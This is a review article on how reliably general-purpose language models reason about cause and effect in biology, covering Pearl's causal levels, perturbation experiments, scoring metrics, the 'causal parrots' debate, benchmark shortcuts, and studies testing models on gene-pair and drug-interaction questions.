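# How reliable general-purpose language models are at causal reasoning in biology

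## What makes a biological answer causally grounded?

General-purpose language models are systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which their developers train on broad text and sell for any task. Biologists ask them causal questions, such as which gene drives which, what a drug will do to a cell, or what an experiment shows. The correct answers depend on the biology rather than on what has been written about it, so a researcher can test a claim by silencing the gene or adding the drug and observing what happens.

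An answer is causally grounded when its claim about cause and effect agrees with the results of interventions and rests on evidence for that effect. The second condition is needed because a model can be right by accident. Suppose a model predicts that silencing gene A will reduce the expression of gene B, and the only basis for the prediction is that both genes are mentioned in the same papers on leukaemia. The prediction may well be correct, but the same method will give a wrong answer for two genes that appear in the same papers and have no effect on each other.

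### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorted questions into three levels. The first is association, or which things occur together, such as whether B is usually active in tumours where A is highly active. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The second is intervention, or what happens if we act, such as whether B will fall if we silence A in these cells. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets x rather than just observing it. The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. For example, if a tumour shrank after a drug that blocks A, would it have shrunk without the drug? This is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given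 that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

Information from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. Data on which genes are active together do not determine what silencing one of them would do. A controlled trial does not determine what would have happened to a particular treated patient without the treatment, because the same patient cannot also go untreated. The problem is stricter for single cells, because sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell. Pearl concluded that a system that learns only by fitting passively collected data stays at the level of association, however much data it has. But language models are trained on text that includes reports of interventions, and researchers dispute whether learning from such reports amounts to causal reasoning.

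Two genes can be strongly correlated even when changing one has no effect on the other. For example, a gene C might switch on both A and B, which do not act on each other. C is active in half of the cells. Given C's state, A and B are on independently of each other, each with probability 0.9 if C is active and 0.1 if it is inactive. B is then on in 82% of the cells that have A on and 18% of the cells that have A off. Anyone with only those two figures would guess that A activates B. But silencing A in every cell would not change C, so B would still be on in 50% of the cells. C is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither acts on the other.

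Reverse causation can also mislead, as confounding does. *Exploiting fluctuations in gene expression to detect causal interactions between genes* points out that a real correlation between genes A and B is also consistent with B driving A. *A Primer on Learning in Bayesian Networks for Computational Biology* describes how to test the direction by knocking out each gene in turn. If inhibiting X restricts the values Y can take, while inhibiting Y leaves X free to take its full range, then X influences Y and Y does not influence X. In the example above, neither knockout would affect the other gene, so a biologist would start looking for a common cause.

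Someone who has measured C can get the right answer without the experiment, provided C is the only common cause. They take the cells with A off, note how often B is on where C is active (0.9) and where it is inactive (0.1), and weight the two by how common each state of C is: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Pearl gives the general formula for this adjustment, and notes that in a three-variable case like this one, no pattern in the data could refute the assumption that C is the only common cause. That is a strong assumption in a cell with thousands of genes, many of them unmeasured in any given study.

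### Direct and ancestral edges

Biologists and statisticians draw such structures as causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The example so far has two arrows, C→A and C→B. If instead A acts on D and D acts on B, the graph has two direct edges, A→D and D→B, but none from A to B. However, silencing A changes B, because it changes D. An ancestral edge means that one gene affects another directly or through intermediates, so this graph has three ancestral edges, A→B as well as the two direct ones. To learn that A→B is indirect, a biologist would have to silence A while holding D fixed, and would then see no change in B.

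Both kinds of edge are useful. *Causal Structure Learning*, a 2017 review of methods, explains that intervening on any ancestor of a variable shifts that variable, so someone who wants to change B needs to know its ancestors. Predicting B under arbitrary interventions on all the other variables requires knowing its direct causes. If a language model says "A does not regulate B" when A acts on B only through other variables, the answer is correct about direct regulation but wrong about total effect. Whether it counts as right depends on which of the two the user meant, and a loosely worded question leaves that unclear.

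In real cells, far more genes affect one another in total than directly. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, analysed 788 genes from a screen in which researchers had silenced each one. They found 131,155 significant effects of one gene on another, about a fifth of all ordered pairs. Their statistical model could represent these with 10,423 direct edges, or 1.7% of pairs. For the median significant pair, the shortest route through the graph carried only about 11% of the total effect, so most influence arrives by many paths at once. In 4,183 pairs, the effect along the shortest route was larger than the total effect, which means that other routes offset part of it. The 10,423 edges are estimates, and an edge that is direct among these 788 genes may still run through a gene outside the set.

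### How a perturbation experiment works

A perturbation is a change a researcher makes to a cell, such as silencing a gene or adding a drug, to see what follows. The standard method for genes is CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), in which a short guide RNA leads a disabled form of the protein Cas9 to a chosen gene. The disabled protein can't cut DNA, but it carries a repressor that reduces the gene's output.

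Perturb-seq, which *High‐Content CRISPR Screening* dates to two papers of December 2016, lets researchers do this to many genes in one pool of cells. They infect the pool with viruses that carry different guides, so each cell receives its guide at random. Days later they sequence the RNA of each cell separately, which identifies the guide and measures the activity of thousands of genes. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) targeted 9,866 genes in K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and ran further screens in K562 and in RPE1, a non-cancerous line from the retina. They kept more than 2.5 million cells, with a median of over 100 per perturbation.

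The causal evidence comes from comparing cells in which A is silenced with control cells. The controls carry guides that match no gene, but they are otherwise exposed to the same virus, grown in the same dish and sequenced in the same way. Because cells receive guides at random, C should be active about as often in both groups. In the graph, silencing A removes the arrow from C to A, so any systematic difference in B between the groups comes from the intervention.

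Researchers test the hypothesis that B's activity follows the same distribution in both groups; if they reject it, B is differentially expressed. In *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) used this test to build an answer key for a language model. For each silenced gene, they compared every other gene's activity with the controls using a rank test (Mann–Whitney), corrected for the number of tests, and drew an ancestral edge to each gene whose activity differed significantly at the 0.05 level. The edges have to be ancestral because differential expression captures the total effect accumulated through the network, as *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* stresses. A change in B after a perturbation of A therefore does not show that A acts on B directly.

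### What the experiment leaves open

In the K562 screen, 2,935 of 9,608 perturbations (30.5%) changed the activity of more than ten genes, as did 12 of the 585 control guides (2.1%). The control figure roughly indicates how often the procedure produces a false positive. Missed effects are harder to count because, with about a hundred cells per perturbation, small changes are lost in the noise. The absence of an edge is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. The share of perturbations with an effect also depends on the counting rule. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* reports that 41% of perturbations in the same screen significantly affect at least one other gene. Brown and colleagues accepted a false discovery rate of 5%, so about 6,500 of the 131,155 effects could be false.

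Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*, add that the measured size of a change can differ between replicates of the same experiment. They therefore do not ask for it in PerturbQA, their set of test questions for language models. Two of the three tasks are to predict whether a gene changes and in which direction, with strict cut-offs for consistency between replicates or for statistical significance. The third is to explain why a group of genes respond alike, or have similar effects when silenced.

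Silencing is also incomplete. Replogle and colleagues measured a median reduction of 85.5% in K562 and 91.6% in RPE1, and a gene that still works at 15% of its normal output will appear to have no effect. Silencing is less effective in cells taken fresh from donors than in laboratory lines. In *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function in primary human CD4+ T cells*, 79% of guides significantly reduced expression of their target. About 7.5% of the perturbations in the 2022 screens also knocked down a neighbouring gene, which may be responsible for the observed effects.

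A causal answer also depends on cellular context, the cell type and state in which someone measures an effect. Replogle and colleagues correlated the responses to the same perturbation across their screens. The median correlation was 0.50 between two K562 screens sampled on different days, and 0.23 between K562 and RPE1. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation across human pluripotent stem cell lines* found that even cells of one type differ by donor. The question "Does A affect B?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the cells. A model that relies on the literature on neurons may give an answer that is true of neurons but wrong according to an answer key from leukaemia cells.

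### What users want, and from which models

A biologist may ask a model to recall a published effect, predict the effect of a perturbation nobody has tried, or infer what caused what from a table of new measurements. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. Recall requires memory of the literature, and prediction requires knowledge that carries over to new genes. Inference from data requires statistical judgement above all. In *Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data*, Svinin, Loo and colleagues (2026) warn that a gene signature can accurately predict a tumour's recurrence and still consist of downstream effects, in which case blocking those genes may not help patients.

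It is hard to tell whether a model recalled an answer or predicted it, because few people know what it was trained on. Wu and colleagues argue that answering PerturbQA requires prediction because only about 3% of its gene pairs are known to interact physically in any setting, and only about 20% share any database annotation. These figures are good evidence that the answers could not be looked up in those databases, but weaker evidence that a language model has not memorized them, since part of the underlying data has been public since 2022.

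Besides general-purpose models, users can choose biological reasoning models, which are language models trained further on biological data or tasks and sometimes joined to a model of DNA, proteins or cells. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), the developers of one such model, rbio1, took a small general model, Qwen2.5-3B, and rewarded it for answers that agreed with virtual cell models, which are programs that predict how a cell responds. *PertMind* (2026) describes a model whose rewards come from measured gene responses instead. The difference matters because a reward from a virtual cell model passes that program's mistakes on to the language model.

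A third group of models learns from cell data and hardly uses language. *Stack* presents a model that takes cells measured under some treatment as its prompt and predicts gene activity for other cells. The large perturbation model in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* can predict the results of CRISPRi perturbations that nobody has run. These models return numbers without a stated mechanism (the chain of causes that a language model offers to support its answer).

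### How to score the answers

Newsham and colleagues asked their model for a probability between 0 and 1 for every ordered pair of genes. A common score for such output is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen real effect above a randomly chosen non-effect. For example, if two real effects receive 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-effects receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a real effect with a non-effect. The real effect has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all five scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

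Plain accuracy is a misleading measure of yes-or-no answers because most gene pairs show no effect. If 10 of 100 pairs have real effects, a model that always answers "no effect" is useless but still right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on real effects and on non-effects. For this model, those rates are 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A useful model might find 6 of the 10 effects and correctly identify 72 of the 90 non-effects. Its plain accuracy is lower, at 78%, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at 70% (the average of 60% and 80%).

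Unlike those two measures, the Brier score tests, at least in part, whether the stated probabilities deserve belief. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where the outcome is 1 if an effect is real and 0 if it isn't, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for a real effect scores 0.04, a forecast of 0.3 for a non-effect scores 0.09, and the mean is 0.065. A constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If half of the effects are real, 0.5 is also the best constant forecast, so 0.25 is the score a forecaster could get without knowing anything about the individual cases. This baseline changes with the share of effects that are real. If only 10% are real, a constant forecast of 0.1 scores 0.09, so a model that scores 0.15 has done worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

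This rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right in 60% of them scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 scored by a constant forecast of 0.5, even though the model is right more often than a coin flip. The model lacks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. About nine of ten claims at 0.9 should be true, but here only six are. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. On balanced cases, the constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because half of the claims are true, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it doesn't separate real effects from non-effects.

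## Do language models reason about causes or repeat what they have read?

In 2023, two groups drew opposite conclusions from similar behaviour in language models. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave GPT models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. The models scored highly without seeing any measurements. Zečević, Willig and colleagues, in *Causal Parrots*, replied that such scores do not show causal inference, because a model can repeat causal statements from its training text.

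The dispute matters in biology because a model that only repeats the literature can reproduce what has been published about a gene, including the mistakes, but can't help predict the effect of a perturbation that nobody has described. Its answer may sound just as fluent in either case.

### The causal parrots argument

The argument has four premises and a conjecture:

1. Passively collected data cannot settle what an intervention would do, unless someone adds causal assumptions.
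2. A language model learns from text. It takes no measurements, and it has no explicit equations for how one variable sets another.
3. Text contains causal facts that people have already worked out, such as the statement that temperature falls with altitude.
4. A model that has met such a fact in training can produce it when someone asks the matching question.
5. The conjecture is that language models get causal questions right only in this way.

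If all five hold, a model can state causal facts correctly without understanding causation, and there is no reason to expect it to be right about causes that no text describes.

Zečević and colleagues illustrate the idea with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption with probability 1/2 and, independently, many laureates with probability 1/2, while a poor country has neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those with high chocolate consumption do. The table of countries alone does not show whether more chocolate would produce more laureates. But a reader who finds the sentence "wealth explains both, and neither affects the other" in ordinary text can answer this question about an intervention, because the sentence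 implies that making a country's chocolate consumption high would leave its probability of having many laureates at 1/4.

The example also shows why the theorem in the first premise does not settle the dispute. The theorem applies to data without causal assumptions, but text contains many such assumptions. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument therefore depends on the conjecture, which is an empirical claim. They write that proving it would require identifying where the causal facts in the training text came from, showing that repeating them is the best answer by the standard used in training, and showing that models do repeat them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and they test only the third.

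The conjecture would be weakened if a model gave correct causal answers that it could not have found in text, and did so more often than surface cues in the questions would allow. One experiment in the paper that proposed the conjecture comes close to showing this. Models were told that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. Some questions used the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and others broke the chain so that the correct answer was no. GPT-3 got none of the six invented-word questions right. GPT-4 got all six right, and its two mistakes in the full set of 15 were on questions with familiar words, where outside knowledge could interfere. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got all 15 right.

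GPT-4 could not have read what a Quab does, so the claim that models only repeat causal facts is too strong. However, fifteen questions is a small test, and chaining two stated causes is a modest skill. The result is still consistent with the narrower claim that models can combine causes they have read about or been given, but that the facts themselves come from text. This claim is also harder to refute. When GPT-4 scored 100% on a set of lettered causal chains where GPT-3 had scored 45%, Zečević and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have trained on an earlier version of their paper. They called this speculation, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI does not publish the training data.

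### Why recall spoils a test

A correct answer is evidence of reasoning only if recall would probably have failed. For example, textbooks state that the tumour suppressor p53 activates the gene CDKN1A. If a model answers that it does, an examiner cannot tell whether the model reasoned or repeated what it had read.

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, examined 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that a large share have this flaw. The high scores on naming causal direction, for example, came from the Tübingen pairs, a public collection of 108 pairs of variables. Kıcıman and colleagues' own experiments showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized all or much of it. Zečević and colleagues add that the collection's makers do not guarantee its answers. One pair is the week of measurement and the protein content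 of a cow's milk, and it is unclear what a correct answer would prove. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* calls the general problem parametric memorization, in which a model reaches the right answer by flawed logic because the solution was in its training data.

Models can also use shortcuts other than memory. Yang and colleagues point out that events in a story usually appear in order, so a model can guess that whatever came earlier was the cause. In multiple-choice tests, it can pick the option whose wording best resembles the question. They propose that a good test should be about causes rather than correlations, allow open-ended answers, let the examiner add factors one at a time, and rule out retrieval.

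Researchers have three main ways to rule out retrieval, and each has a drawback. Invented names prevent a model from recalling the answer, but they also remove the biology, so a model that reasons perfectly about genes called Quab and Blaong may still lack useful knowledge of real ones. Experiments newer than the training data keep the real genes, which makes them the best choice for biology, but they stop working as tests for later models that train on them. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that concern about such contamination led to CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions drawn from recent articles. The third option is to generate formal problems by program, which provides a constant supply of new ones.

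### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. Its 10,000 questions cover all three of Pearl's levels (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Each item starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables and a query about it (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). A program computes the correct answer, and a template turns the problem into a short English story that gives the graph and some probabilities. The model must answer yes or no.

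Early models scored only slightly above chance. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions, tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. These scores are weaker evidence against the parrots argument than they seem, because much simpler methods score nearly as well. The team trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions. It scored 87% overall and 100% on questions about collider bias (a correlation that appears when someone selects cases by a common effect).

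The shortcut is easiest to see in questions about average treatment effects. A typical question gives the chance of X with and without Y, then asks whether doing Y would make X more likely. Comparing the two numbers is the wrong method when there is a confounder, like gene C in the earlier example, so a model that did only that would do badly on a test with many such cases. But in CLadder's questions of this type, the comparison separates the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, even when the story includes as many as seven probabilities.

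Models can pick up these patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably not seen CLadder, and they scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 of its questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, all scored above 94%. The smallest, with three billion parameters, improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which would be surprising if they were learning a difficult method. Many public repositories contain copies of CLadder, so the commercial models may well have trained on it too.

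Clarke and colleagues then removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, which left the questions without a unique quantitative solution. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This small drop does not rule out causal reasoning, because a competent reasoner without the graph might also fall back on comparing the probabilities, which often gives the right answer in CLadder. Stronger evidence comes from CounterBench, a recent test with similar design and wording, on which models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance. If those models had used a general method for computing causal effects on CLadder, it should have worked on CounterBench too.

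The random forest shows that the shortcuts would be enough, but not that the models rely on them. Two earlier findings suggest that they may not. Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns in their questions with nonsense words and saw almost no change in scores, and Pacchiardi and colleagues ranked CLadder among the tests least open to shortcuts. But nonsense nouns leave the numbers and sentence templates in place, where Clarke and colleagues found the patterns. A score above 90% on CLadder is therefore poor evidence that a model can reason about interventions. Even a score achieved without shortcuts would cover only problems in which someone supplies the graph, whereas CausalPitfalls, discussed in a later section, starts from raw data.

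### Questions about HIV drugs

In clinical pharmacology, questions about the same drugs can be posed at all three of Pearl's levels. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, used HIV treatment, where patients often take other medicines that may interact with their antiretroviral drugs. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each write 30 yes-or-no questions, with answers and explanations. An associational question asks whether a complication is more common in patients who take two drugs together. An interventional question asks what would happen if a patient on one drug started the other. A counterfactual question asks whether a patient who had the complication would have avoided it without the combination.

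Seven models, including the two that had written the questions, then answered all 60 questions five times each from a short prompt. All seven are from older generations, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.32 to 0.96. Models from different families agreed much less, with kappas from close to zero for the worst pair to 0.52 for the best.

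Agreement with the original answers was lower still, ranging from 0.15 to 0.41, and fell from each of Pearl's levels to the next. The AUROC figures below are averages over the ten model-platform combinations that Prosperi and colleagues report. Six specialists in pharmacy, infectious disease and HIV also rated the questions, answers and explanations from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much they agreed with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

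| Level | Kappa with original answers, compared with overall | Mean AUROC | Mean expert rating | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 0.12 higher | 0.73 | 3.55 | 0.54 |
| Intervention | 0.01 higher | 0.66 | 3.34 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual | 0.12 lower | 0.62 | 3.37 | 0.33 |

Models did worst on counterfactual questions, but individual models also failed on interventions. Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on intervention questions when the researchers sent them one at a time. It correctly identified 80% of the cases where the original answer was yes and only 20% of those where it was no, so it said yes about 80% of the time whatever the original answer was. It was also the most consistent model in the study, with a kappa of 0.96 between its own runs, so getting the same answer from a model five times evidently doesn't show that the answer is right.

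The original answers are doubtful, because language models wrote them. In one scenario, a patient with a history of muscle disease takes the HIV drug bictegravir and is about to start atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The original answer was that the risk of muscle damage would not increase, because the two drugs do not interact. In 47 of 50 runs, the models' answer was that the risk would increase. This is arguably the better answer, because atorvastatin can damage muscle without any interaction, as several of the experts pointed out. One expert also judged another original answer, about dolutegravir and simvastatin, to be wrong.

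Prosperi and colleagues therefore say that their results measure consistency, not correctness. The decline at the counterfactual level may also be partly due to the questions, since the experts agreed least on these and no trial could settle them. The study does show that these models' answers depended on the context as well as on the pharmacology. When the researchers attached a relevant document to the question, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with itself fell from 0.96 to 0.78, and its answers came no closer to the original ones. While writing its questions, the same model had cited a treatment guideline on a website every time, although it had no internet access.

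### Reading a stated cause

If models get their causal facts from text, it matters how well they read it. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models passages from 12 datasets, some medical and others from news or finance. The models had to detect whether a passage states a causal link and, if so, extract the words for the cause and the effect. The best detector, a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, averaged 49.57% on detection but scored only 2.46% on extraction. The best extractor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, averaged 47.12% on extraction.

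The annotators marked a statement as causal only if the text asserted causation as fact. "Smoking damages the lungs" counts, but "The article links coffee to longevity" and "Scientists believe X causes Y" do not. This rule fits biology awkwardly because the causal statements in a research paper are mostly its authors' claims, and a biologist would want these included and labelled as claims.

The two best models at detecting causal links scored higher on single sentences without a causal word (66% and 63%) than on those with one (48% and 49%), although Anuyah and colleagues say that models did best on explicit links within one sentence. This is probably because the negative examples for the explicit task also contained causal words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown", so a model that reacted to the word alone would get them wrong. Several small models scored below 5% on detection. Guessing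 on a yes-or-no question would normally score far higher, so these models probably failed to answer in the required form.

Newer commercial models appear to be much better at identifying causal relations in text. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) reports that recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with one another on 88–91% of causal relations between events, while human annotators typically agree on 30–70%. This agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate, because models that learned from similar text may share mistakes. Zhao and colleagues describe one such mistake in several earlier GPT models, which tended to report causes where there were none. They suggest this happens because writers mark causal links with words like "therefore" but seldom say that two events are unrelated.

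Even perfect extraction of causal claims from papers would be far from enough to establish whether those claims are true. Suppose a paper states that silencing gene A reduces expression of gene B. A model can extract this claim correctly from that sentence alone, even if the experiment was faulty. Establishing whether A affects B requires evidence that the sentence doesn't contain about whether the guide RNA also hit a neighbouring gene, whether other laboratories saw the same effect, and whether the result holds outside the cells in the paper.

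### When recall is good enough

Recall works well for a biologist when many experiments have established an effect, the question is about the type of cell used in those experiments, and a reference can confirm the answer in minutes. Drafting the causal graph of a well-studied pathway is one such task, because experiments will correct the draft. Even Zečević and colleagues recommend language models as a head start for such work. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge much as a panel of experts would, but could not yet discover new knowledge or support high-stakes decisions with enough precision. Their assessment of the models is three years old, but the distinction between known and new effects is still useful because it depends on the question, not the model.

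Recall misleads a model when the question differs from the literature in a way its wording does not reveal. For example, the user may be working with retinal cells while most of the papers describe leukaemia cells, or may ask about an obscure gene whose name resembles that of a famous one. Questions whose true answer is "no effect" are especially risky, because papers seldom report that one gene does not affect another, and most of the models in the HIV study were better at recognizing a yes than a no. A large number of publications does not make recall reliable either. In a test on gene pairs, described in the next section, published evidence did not predict the effects that experiments measured.

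## Can they say which gene acts on which?

Newsham and colleagues asked a language model about the effect of each of 100 cancer genes on each of the others, and compared the answers with experiments. This took 9,900 questions. They started with the genes that Replogle and colleagues had both silenced and measured, and chose the 100 that cancer abstracts mention most often. The model was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google that can run on one graphics processor.

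The answer key was the ancestral graph described earlier, which has an edge from gene A to gene B wherever silencing A significantly changed B's activity. It had only 201 edges, about 2% of those possible, so the team used AUROC instead of accuracy.

The model was prompted to act as an expert biologist and return a number from 0, for no causal effect, to 1, for a very strong one. The prompt also labeled this number a probability, which is not the same as strength, because a biologist can be certain that a weak effect exists. AUROC uses only the order of the answers, so the confusion probably did limited harm to the scores, but an answer of 0.25 can't be taken to mean a one-in-four chance.

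### One pair under six prompts

Newsham and colleagues illustrated their method with two genes, ATR and CD47. ATR's protein detects DNA damage, and CD47's sits on the cell surface. In the experiments, silencing ATR changed CD47, but silencing CD47 did not change ATR. The table shows Gemma's answers for both directions as the researchers added information to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | ATR → CD47 | CD47 → ATR |
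|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The disease the cells came from | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Standard descriptions of both genes | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Published passages about the link | 0.75 or more | 0.00 |
| A false denial of the link | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Contradictory statements | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Given only the two names, the model ranked the two directions correctly, and naming the disease (chronic myelogenous leukaemia) widened the gap between them. But this is only one pair, and a random guess would be right half the time.

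When given the gene descriptions, the model no longer gave the correct answer. The descriptions cover DNA repair for ATR and cell adhesion for CD47, but not how one gene might affect the other, and the model apparently treated this omission as evidence against an effect.

The published passages did the opposite, because they contained the answer. One of them reports that a drug against ATR limits the induction of CD47 in tumour cells. Turning that sentence into "ATR affects CD47" is a reading task, and the false denial shows the drawback of relying on the text in the prompt. Gemma's answer had leaned towards the true direction without any help, but it dropped to zero when the prompt contained a sentence denying it. With contradictory statements Gemma answered 0.75, much as if it had seen only the supporting ones, although the contradiction should have lowered its confidence.

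### All 9,900 pairs

The team made the full set of 105 prompts by combining seven versions of the experimental context, five kinds of information about the genes and three instructions about written reasoning. The table shows selected mean AUROCs over ten runs, all without written reasoning.

| Information about the genes | No context | Disease and type of measurement | Disease, measurement and experiment |
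|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.625 | 0.623 |
| Gene descriptions | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.600 |
| Published passages | 0.551 | 0.567 | 0.586 |
| Published passages with a caveat | 0.547 | 0.562 | 0.575 |

The best of the 105 prompts scored 0.625. That prompt named the disease and explained that the experiment measured RNA, but it gave no information about the genes themselves.

An AUROC of 0.625 is modestly useful to a laboratory that has to decide which experiments to run first. If the scores of real effects and of non-effects follow two bell curves of equal width, testing the top-ranked tenth of the pairs, 990 of them, would find about 40 of the 201 real effects, compared with about 20 for a random tenth. But about 950 of the 990 pairs would still show no effect. Newsham and colleagues propose a similarly modest use for the model's scores, as a starting point for methods that infer the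 graph from data.

The ten runs of each prompt agreed closely, with a standard error of only 0.0016 for the best prompt. That error reflects the randomness in the model's answers but leaves out the uncertainty from having only 201 real effects. A standard approximation based on that count puts the 95% margin on the AUROC at about ±0.04, and the margin is probably wider because the pairs share genes. Gemma's best result is clearly above chance, but the differences among the better prompts mean little.

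Adding published passages lowered the score in every experimental context. Newsham and colleagues suspect that the extra text made the model more uncertain and less willing to give high numbers. This can't be the full explanation, because lowering every answer would leave their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The passages must have changed the order, probably by raising the numbers for pairs that papers discuss together. That would help only if such pairs were more likely to show an effect in these cells.

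Written reasoning did not help either. In one version the model wrote a sentence or two before answering, and in a guided version it gave evidence for an effect, then evidence against, then a conclusion. The guided version lowered AUROC by 0.02 for the best prompt and by 0.07 for the prompt that described the experiment, and its largest gain was less than 0.01. For ATR and CD47, the model wrote that DNA repair and cell adhesion had no apparent direct relationship and concluded that an effect was unlikely. This is a reasonable argument against a direct effect, but the answer key recorded total effects, which include indirect ones.

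Newsham and colleagues also tried treating the model's answers as direct edges. If it gave A→D and D→B, they added A→B before scoring. Most AUROCs fell, but including published passages in the prompt now helped in some cases, and the best prompt, with an AUROC of 0.607, included them. The researchers suggest that the literature may be more useful for identifying direct effects than total ones. This would make sense, since a paper usually reports that one protein acts on another and seldom lists all the downstream changes.

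For comparison, the team scored STRING, a database that combines experiments, computational predictions and text mining to rate how strongly two proteins are associated. Its AUROC was 0.460, slightly worse than guessing and below Gemma's score with any prompt. Outscoring STRING is not very impressive, though, because STRING gives a pair the same score in both directions and its makers never meant the score to express causation. The team had to remove the direction of each link from the answer key before scoring it. By contrast, *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026) reports that related genes from a database of known relations generally predict a perturbation's effects better than those chosen by a language model.

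### Published evidence and measured effects

To find out why the literature had not helped, Newsham and colleagues checked whether gene pairs discussed in papers were more likely to show a measured effect. They used PubTator 3.0, a tool that extracts statements about genes from papers, and found at least one passage for 5,762 of the pairs. Of these, 123 (2.1%) showed an effect, compared with 78 (1.9%) of the 4,138 pairs without a passage. If papers and effects were unrelated, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in five (p = 0.2075).

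That is weak evidence for or against an association. In these counts, a pair with a passage was 1.13 times as likely to show an effect as a pair without one (rough 95% interval 0.86 to 1.5). The data are therefore compatible both with no relationship and with pairs that have a passage being 50% more likely to show an effect.

The test was also crude, because it checked whether a passage existed and ignored its content. The team had searched for statements that two genes associate, interact or correlate, and such statements don't show which gene acts on the other. A report that two proteins bind in neurons counted as much as a knockdown experiment in leukaemia cells. All 100 genes are also well-known cancer genes, which papers mention together for many reasons, such as two of them being mutated in the same tumour. A published link between two obscure genes might be more informative.

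The result does suggest that counting papers is a poor way to predict which gene pairs will respond in K562 cells. A biologist who picks the well-published pairs from a list of cancer genes will do little better than someone who picks at random. The result doesn't show whether a model could do better by finding the few papers that describe the right intervention in the right cells. A later section discusses this retrieval question.

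### Larger models and the sign of an effect

Newsham and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, which was small at the time and is now old. They expected larger models, and models trained to reason, to do better. *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* (Noel, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on a related question. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and turn genes up or down. The researchers named a transcription factor and a target gene, and asked whether the factor activates the gene, represses it, or has an unknown effect. They took the correct answers from TRRUST, a database of 8,432 such pairs that curators collected from papers.

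Averaged over four kinds of pair, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 45.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44.8%. Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 37.8% and 36.3%, not far above the 33.0% from random guessing. These scores are poor for a test of recall, since the answers had been published years earlier.

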